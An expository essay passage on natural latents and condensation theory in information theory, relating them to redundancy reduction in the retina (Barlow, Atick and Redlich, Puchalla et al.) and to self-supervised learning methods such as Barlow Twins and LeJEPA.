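Chan, Lang and Jenner give an example with physical quantities. Two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones, so either position reveals the sign of the other. Physicists also describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Suppose both particles are near +5 or both near −5, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The two positions share almost exactly 1 bit, while the average and the difference share none. The average and the difference are also the two wave patterns of a two-pixel picture, so the example has the same structure as the bicycle's paint.

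Wentworth replied that the local, causal structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it. He thought it made no sense to use variables that mix the states of five far-apart patches of space. That leaves some freedom in how to describe each patch, but he argued that it doesn't affect natural abstractions. For whole patches this is correct, because relabelling a patch's values, for example by changing Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change mutual information. If the variables are smaller than the patches, he wanted small sets of them redrawn together.

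One critic objected that the centre of mass and the distances from it seemed a perfectly reasonable description of many particles, even though it mixes all of them. The critic added that local changes can add up to a global one if their neighbourhoods overlap. In the close-up, for example, a series of at most about 1.3 million steps, each mixing only two neighbouring pixels, can turn the 1,600 pixels into wave patterns.

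Wentworth's answer holds if the mixing has a limited range. Suppose each new value depends only on pixels within ten places of it. In a patch 100 pixels wide, the central 80 by 80 values then depend only on pixels inside the patch, so one can still infer the paint from the patch. A physicist who commented on the exchange faces a similar problem in quantum mechanics, where researchers try to define separate branches of the universe. They too rely on space, requiring that the branches stay the same under any operation on a single patch but not under operations that mix patches.

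The reply works better for gears than for pencils. Locality divides a gear into patches of metal, and neighbouring patches turn together. But locality doesn't pick out the world's pencils, which are scattered and have to be found first. One possible approach is to use the patches inside each pencil to identify a rigid object made of certain materials, then treat those objects as the chunks. That second step still requires a reason to list pencils separately from twigs.

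### A latent for every subset of the chunks

Much information is in some chunks but not others. If a photograph shows a red frame, a black saddle and a white wall, the red is redundant across the patches of the frame but absent from the wall, so a strong natural latent over all the patches can't include it.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows a separate latent Λ_S for every subset S of the chunks. The red paint would go in the latent for the subset of frame patches. Most subsets have a constant latent, and each chunk must be recoverable from the latents whose subsets include it.

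*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the staff must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Putting shared material in its own notebook saves the staff from fetching it twice.

For a set A of chunks, the conditioned score measures this cost:

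score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents whose subsets contain S and more), added up over every S that overlaps A

The score can't be lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the chunks in A. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this minimum for every A.

In *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as cat or dog. The topic is 1 bit, and each word's choice within the topic adds 1 more. The table compares how many bits three ways of filing this information use.

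| Question | Least possible | Topic filed under all three words | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Only filing the topic under all three words is perfect. The other arrangements fetch the topic more than once for some questions.

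A perfect condensation also removes much of the trouble with merging. If A₁ and A₂ are two separate groups of chunks, their mutual information is H(X_A₁) + H(X_A₂) − H(X_A₁, X_A₂). Each of these entropies is a sum over latents, and the subtraction leaves only the latents that overlap both groups. An observer can therefore read off what any two merged chunks share. In the four memory cells, A belongs to cells 1 and 2, and B to cells 3 and 4. Each latent overlaps both groups when the cells are divided into {1, 3} and {2, 4}, so those groups share 2 bits, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} share nothing because neither latent overlaps both.

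Shamir's shares have no perfect condensation. Any two of them are independent, so no latent that carries information could belong to more than one share. Each share would need its own 2.32 bits, 9.29 in total, but the four shares together have only 4.64 bits of entropy. The three bits with even parity have no perfect condensation for the same reason. Demski notes that some systems don't allow even an approximately perfect condensation.

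### From condensations to natural latents

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) connects the two theories. Given a good condensation and any group of chunks, all the latents that belong to two or more of those chunks together form an approximate weak natural latent over the group. For the whole photograph, these latents are the colours of the frame, the saddle and the wall, since losing one patch loses none of them.

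A group has a strong natural latent only if its members have almost no information that is shared by some of them but not all. The frame patches meet this condition, so the red paint is a strong natural latent over them. Conversely, any strong natural latent gives a simple condensation with at most twice the error. In this condensation, the latent goes in the notebook with every tag, each chunk goes in its own notebook, and the other notebooks are empty.

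If two people condense the same chunks perfectly, each person's latent for a given subset is a function of the other's latents for that subset and all larger ones. The uniqueness of natural latents is the special case where the subset contains every chunk, so no larger one exists. If the condensations are imperfect, information can leak into neighbouring subsets, and the theorem compares somewhat larger bundles of latents.

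Gillen and Chiang illustrate this with 36 points that form four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two groups. All the points share the shape, the points in each group share that group's centre, and the points in each cluster share that cluster's centre. The score is good but not perfect, because a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes a less strict version, in which a latent has to be recoverable from any sufficiently large number of the chunks in its subset, rather than from every one. In his example, each observation is the sum of one roll each of two different biased dice. Observations that use the same die share its bias, but it takes many of them to estimate that bias. Shamir's secret, together with its slope, also passes this version if two shares count as enough. Eisenstat notes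 that this version has no clear connection with the score.

Condensation doesn't answer the objection that somebody chose the chunks. Demski explains that Eisenstat calls them "givens" rather than "observables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Demski suggests treating the givens as the questions an observer wants to answer.

Kirchner's experiments with text show how much this choice can matter. Kirchner took candidate concepts from the internal activity of language models and used word positions as the chunks. In 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, one method found a feature for "once upon a time there was a", which gave information about all eight positions. In random 12-word stretches of web text, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits compared with storing every word separately. Kirchner concludes that the concepts in web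 text don't line up with word positions, not that web text lacks shared concepts, and suggests using grammatical units such as phrases instead.

### Distance, time and stability

Wentworth prefers to choose parts by their distance in space. This suits the gas and the magnet, where far-apart regions are nearly independent once an observer knows the gas's temperature or the magnet's direction. But it doesn't determine how big each chunk should be or how many an observer needs. Eisenstat points out that colour samples close together reveal less about the shape of a region than the same number scattered over it.

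For example, suppose a line one metre long is black up to some random point and white after it. Ten evenly spaced samples give about 3.4 bits about where the colour changes, while ten samples within one centimetre in the middle give about 1.1 bits. Eisenstat proposes counting a set of observations as sufficient if every point of the region is within some distance of one of them. The analyst again has to choose the distance, and a good choice may not exist. For instance, a tree and one of its branches may be too similar in size for any distance to separate their shapes.

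Parts separated in time give different results from parts separated in space, even for the same object. All the patches in one photograph share the light that fell on the bicycle, so a white frame under an orange street lamp can look the same as an orange frame in daylight. Photographs taken on different days under different lights share the paint, the shape of the frame and any old dents. Comparing photographs over time is therefore better for learning about one particular bicycle, but it requires choosing a timescale, because the paint lasts for years while the position of the pedals may last only until the next ride.

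A third possibility is to keep only information that survives under many divisions. Suppose a coin toss assigns every chunk to Alice or to Bob. If k chunks hold copies of some information, both of them receive it with probability

1 − 2^(1−k)

If a fair coin flip decides whether each chunk goes to Alice or Bob, the probability that both get a copy of a piece of information is 50% when there are two copies and 99.8% when there are ten. The rule also works for information that no single chunk contains. With twenty of Shamir's shares, any two of which reveal the secret, Alice and Bob can both work it out with a probability of 99.996%. Making twenty shares requires a prime number larger than 5.

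Stability is a good check, but it can't replace the other rules, because it has to start from some list of pieces. If observers could also recode the pieces however they liked, nothing would be stable. If a set of quantities has a continuous joint distribution, replacing each one with its percentile given the ones before it produces equally many independent quantities. The test therefore has to allow only regroupings of fixed pieces, and space and time are the most plausible sources of those pieces.

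Even then, different divisions may produce concepts that match only loosely. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, which repeatedly moves one step up or down at random. An analyst can use the walk's position at some cut point as a latent, then cut each half again, and so on. This explains the walk exactly wherever the cuts are, because the walk's past and future are independent given its present position.

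Suppose Alice first cuts a walk of 1,000 steps at step 500, while Bob's cuts include steps 400 and 600. The walk starts at zero and is typically about 22 away from it at step 500. Someone who knows Bob's two positions can estimate the position at step 500 to within about 7, or to within about 2 if they also know the positions at steps 490 and 510. None of Bob's latents corresponds to Alice's, but a few of them together nearly determine it. Eisenstat leaves open whether a closer match is possible, and whether the same is true of a magnet near its critical temperature, which contains regions of every size.

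## The retina: removing redundancy and using it

Each photoreceptor, or light-sensitive cell, samples one small patch of a scene, so the eye divides the scene into chunks that nobody chose. Neighbouring patches usually look alike, so the cells' signals overlap heavily. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have argued for efficient coding, the idea that the nervous system should remove this redundancy because repeating information wastes the limited capacity of nerve fibres. This seems to conflict with the theory of natural latents, in which information repeated across many chunks is what is worth having a concept for.

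The psychologist Fred Attneave, in 1954, and Barlow, in 1961, both published the idea that the brain could exploit the high redundancy of natural images by recoding them with fewer neurons. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow recalls learning of Attneave's article when he presented similar ideas to a discussion group in Cambridge. He stresses that the recoding loses no information, because the input can be reconstructed exactly from the output.

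Part of the conflict comes from the word itself. Shannon defined redundancy as the share of a message's capacity that goes unused:

R = 1 − H/C

Shannon's redundancy is R = 1 − H/C, where H is the entropy of the messages and C is the most that the same number of symbols could carry. *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) gives the example of an imaginary creature whose DNA has the letter A half the time, T a quarter of the time, and C and G an eighth each. Each letter has 1.75 bits of entropy but could carry 2, so R is 12.5%. If the letters are independent, none of them provides information about another, and a natural latent over them is a constant. The three bits with even parity have R = 1/3, although any two of them are independent. So a system can be redundant in Shannon's sense without being redundant in Wentworth's.

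### Predicting the eye's filters

Signals leave the retina through ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. In bright light, a typical ganglion cell adds up the light in a small central area and subtracts the light in the surrounding ring, or does the reverse. If the light in the ring predicts the light in the centre well, the subtraction removes the predictable part of the signal.

Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, turned this into a numerical prediction. They treated a scene as a sum of wave patterns, as in the photograph of the bicycle. In natural scenes, a pattern with twice as many stripes per degree of vision is typically half as strong. A filter that amplifies each pattern in proportion to its fineness makes them all equally strong, which removes the correlations between neighbouring outputs. Engineers call this whitening.

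According to Atick's review, retinal filters measured in bright light whiten coarse patterns. As patterns get finer, the filters stop amplifying the signal and then weaken it, which the theory explains by noise. Light arrives as photons, and the random variation in their number is about equally strong in patterns of every fineness, so fine patterns contain mostly noise, which whitening would amplify. Atick and Redlich therefore assumed that the retina suppresses noise as well as removing correlations.

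Their theory predicts how the filter should change as the light fades. Noise overtakes the signal in patterns finer than a certain limit. This limit is proportional to the square root of the light level, so it becomes ten times coarser when a scene is a hundred times dimmer. A cell should subtract the signal from its surroundings in bright light and add it in very dim light. The theory also predicts that the faintest contrast an eye can detect is the same at every light level for coarse patterns, but ten times higher for fine patterns when the light is a hundred times dimmer.

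Atick found that the predicted curves agreed well with 1967 measurements of the faintest gratings people could see at different light levels. He called the prediction parameter-free, but the curves depend on several constants that had to be set, including the strength of the noise, although the same values serve at every light level. The theory fits single ganglion cells only qualitatively. It assumes that all cells have the same filter, but real cells differ.

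### How much do ganglion cells repeat?

Cells whose filters have the predicted shape may still send redundant signals. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, measured this redundancy directly. They cut a section containing the retina from the eyes of larval tiger salamanders and placed it on an array of electrodes with the ganglion cells facing down. They then projected short films onto it, mostly of woodland, repeating each one 100 to 300 times while recording the electrical pulses of many cells at once.

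For two cells a and b and a film S, they defined the fractional redundancy as

[I(Rₐ; S) + I(R_b; S) − I(Rₐ, R_b; S)] / min{I(Rₐ; S), I(R_b; S)}

where Rₐ and R_b are the cells' responses. It is 0 if the cells provide independent information about the film and 1 if one cell adds nothing to the other.

Among 1,838 pairs of cells, the most redundant shared about 50% of their information, but most pairs were nearly independent, even when the cells were neighbours. Some cells half a millimetre apart still shared information, although the centre of a typical cell's receptive field has a radius of only about a tenth of a millimetre. Puchalla and colleagues estimated that a typical cell shares at least 5% of its information with each of about 114 others. Adding up this shared information, they concluded that the retina represents visual information about ten times over.

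Their model shows how small overlaps produce such a large total. Suppose each cell carries one unit of information and each pair overlaps by 10%. If the overlaps are spread evenly, each new cell repeats a tenth of whatever the earlier cells already carry together:

Iₙ₊₁ = 0.9 Iₙ + 1

The total can never exceed 10 units. Fifty cells carry 9.95 units, and a hundred come within a thousandth of a unit of the limit. Either half of the hundred therefore carries almost all the information in the full hundred, so groups of cells are strongly redundant even though any single cell carries only a tenth of the total.

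The tenfold figure is an extrapolation from pairs of cells, and pairs can fail to show how larger groups depend on each other, as with the three bits with even parity. Like interaction information, the formula also gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy. In *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2011) point out that the usual estimates, which find small groups of cells mildly redundant, average over all patterns of activity. Some patterns could therefore be synergistic even if the average is not.

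Puchalla and colleagues also showed the retinas a flickering checkerboard whose squares changed independently. The estimated repetition barely fell, from 11.0 times to 10.8, so most of it comes from the wiring of the retina, not from the similarity of neighbouring parts of a scene. When two cells receive signals from the same photoreceptors, their agreement is weak evidence that the scene itself is redundant.

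These results come from salamanders. Mammals have more types of ganglion cell, which might reduce the overlap, but their receptive fields also cover each point of the scene dozens of times. A commentary on the salamander study, *Retinal Coding of Visual Scenes*, calls the optic nerve's million or so fibres an information bottleneck, which makes heavy repetition there surprising.

Later work has found redundancy in some places and less than expected in others. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, trace redundancy to cells that don't simply add up the light in their receptive fields. Earlier in the pathway, *A heterogeneous population code at the first synapse of vision* reports that neighbouring cones, the photoreceptors used in daylight, respond differently to light. This variation reduces the redundancy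 that similar neighbouring patches of a scene would otherwise cause.

### Barlow changes his mind

Barlow had already given up on compression in 2001, for other reasons. The two human optic nerves have just over two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has about a billion neurons, roughly 500 per fibre. The cortex can't contain more information about the scene than the nerves deliver, so if its capacity is larger, its redundancy must be larger too.

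He also argued that a compressed code would make learning difficult. Suppose an animal has to learn which of 1,000 situations lead to food. Ten on–off neurons could give each situation its own pattern, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But each neuron would then be active in about half the situations, so the frequency of a particular situation could not be read from any one neuron's activity. Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin calculated that reliable counting takes about as many neurons as there are situations, here about 1,000. Networks that can adjust their connections need fewer, but still far more than ten.

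Barlow continued to treat redundancy as important evidence. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, had already argued that the redundancy of sensory messages supplies the knowledge in an animal's model of its surroundings. In the later paper he concluded that the brain needs to know about redundancy and that reducing it matters much less. A good code should turn hidden redundancy, in which elements depend on each other, into manifest redundancy, in which some elements are more common than others.

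Flips of a coin with unknown bias show the difference. If every bias is equally likely, each flip on its own is as likely to be heads as tails, so there is no manifest redundancy. But the flips are dependent, because each is evidence about the bias. Once an observer learns that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the flips are independent for that observer, with 0.469 bits of entropy each. By Shannon's measure, each flip is then 53% redundant, and all of that redundancy is manifest.

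By Wentworth's criterion, the flips shared information for this observer at first but no longer do, as with Bob and his familiar die. This fits Barlow's remark that sensory signals become redundant only once an animal has learned to predict them. Learning removes the redundancy that Wentworth is interested in, while creating redundancy in the engineer's sense.

### A thousand pixels with one brightness

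Suppose a scene has 1,000 pixels that all share one brightness. That brightness is normally distributed across scenes, with a standard deviation of 10 units. Each pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the eye records each pixel to the nearest whole unit.

| What the code records | Bits for the brightness | Bits for the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel separately | not separate | not separate | 5,377 |
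| The brightness once, then each pixel's difference from it | 8 | 2,105 | 2,113 |
| The brightness only | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The second code is the efficient one in Attneave and Barlow's original sense, because it loses no information. It uses less than half as many bits by encoding the brightness only once. Wyner studied this arrangement of shared and private messages.

The brightness is also the natural latent over any two large groups of pixels. The pixels are independent once the brightness is known, so it mediates exactly between the groups. The average of 500 pixels gives the brightness to within about 0.045 units, so either half of the scene provides 7.8 of the 8.3 bits that all the unrounded pixels would provide together. This half-bit shortfall is the same as for a coin's exact bias.

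This resolves most of the conflict. The criterion identifies what the pixels share, and an efficient code has to find that shared brightness in order to send it once instead of a thousand times. The two ideas still differ in how they treat the rest of the scene. The natural latent leaves out all of the noise, but noise takes up more than 99% of the efficient code because a lossless code has to keep it.

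### Where the two aims part

Noise causes the first disagreement, because removing correlations can conflict with keeping useful information. Whitening this scene would turn it into 1,000 equally strong signals, one carrying the brightness and 999 carrying only noise. This would require amplifying the noise about 316 times as much as the brightness. Atick and Redlich avoided this problem by suppressing noise.

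Noise can also enter after the eye has coded the scene. Suppose the brightness takes 8 bits and each has a 1% chance of flipping on the way to the brain. The chance that at least one bit arrives wrong is then 7.7%. If the eye sends every bit three times and the brain takes a majority vote on each, the chance falls to 0.24%, but the message is three times as long. Removing redundancy therefore makes the code more efficient but also more vulnerable to this noise.

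Puchalla and colleagues suggest error correction as one use for the redundancy they found, though they add that it may have no use at all. A 2016 paper by Jason Prentice and colleagues provides some evidence for error correction. According to its abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Neurons in the Human Eye Are Organized for Error Correction*, the joint activity of ganglion cells falls into clusters that are easy to tell apart, and repeating a stimulus reliably produces the same cluster.

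An animal may also have no use for what the parts of a scene share. A ripe berry might reflect 20% more light than the leaves around it at both noon and dusk, even though the overall brightness changes enormously. An animal looking for berries needs that ratio. The eye's sensitivity to coarse contrasts stays constant across light levels, which means the eye largely divides out the shared brightness, the quantity that the criterion selects. Barlow warns against concluding that the retina discards this information, because other nerve fibres often carry it. He adds that removing a known component makes everything else easier to detect.

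Conversely, an animal may need information that only one pixel contains. Suppose one pixel is 6 units darker than the rest because an insect is sitting there. An observer who looks at pixels one at a time would not find this unusual, since a pixel differs from its long-run average by at least 6 units more than half the time. An observer who knows the scene's brightness expects noise that large only about twice in a billion pixels. No other pixel reveals the insect, so it isn't part of the natural latent, but knowing the natural latent makes it stand out. Part of Barlow's argument in 1989 was that a model of what usually happens lets an animal notice exceptions at once.

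### Learning from two views

Some methods for training neural networks combine the two ideas. Barlow Twins, which Jure Zbontar and colleagues published in 2021 and named after Horace Barlow, needs no labelled data. The network turns each of two distorted copies of an image into a list of features. Training pushes each feature towards perfect correlation with itself across the two copies and towards zero correlation with every other feature.

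If the copies are treated as the parts, the first requirement is for redundancy and the second is for an efficient code. Without the second, every feature could record the same brightness. The designer determines what the copies share by choosing the distortions, so the problem of choosing the parts returns. For example, a network trained on copies that differ in colour learns to ignore colour, even if colour is useful later.

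A 2026 proof shows when a closely related method recovers the variables behind the images. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume that a scene depends on hidden variables z, such as an object's position and speed, which are independent and normally distributed. An unknown process turns z into an image. In the second view, each variable has changed slightly:

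z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh noise and ρ is the correlation between the views. LeJEPA, the method they study, trains the features of the two views to agree while keeping the features as a whole normally distributed. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best possible features are then the hidden variables themselves, up to a rotation.

This is because distorting a variable weakens the agreement. If ρ is 0.9, a feature proportional to a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 between the views, a purely quadratic feature 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73, so the features that agree best are undistorted. The proof also shows that, among worlds whose variables are independent, have the same distribution in both views and change between them by added noise, only normally distributed variables guarantee this recovery.

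A rotation can mix variables, so one feature might combine position and speed. This would not matter much to Wentworth and Lorell, since a natural latent is also unique only up to relabelling. The bigger difference is that the theorem doesn't require the variables to be redundant. It still applies at ρ = 0.9, where the two views share only about 1.2 bits about each variable, too little for either view to determine it. The method finds whatever the views share most, even when no good natural latent exists.

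In simulations that met the assumptions, LeJEPA and VICReg, a close relative of Barlow Twins, both recovered up to 1,024 hidden variables almost perfectly. Klindt and colleagues also trained a network on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they set the joint angles at random, as the theory assumes, the features accounted for up to 95% of the variation in the angles. When a trained controller moved the arm towards goals, the result depended on the time between the two views. With consecutive frames, the features accounted for 71% of the variation in one joint's angle and almost none in the other's. With views eight frames apart, they accounted for about 80% in each, and no interval gave more than 87% for either joint. The controller's movements broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Klindt and colleagues recommend gathering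 training data with movements closer to a random walk.
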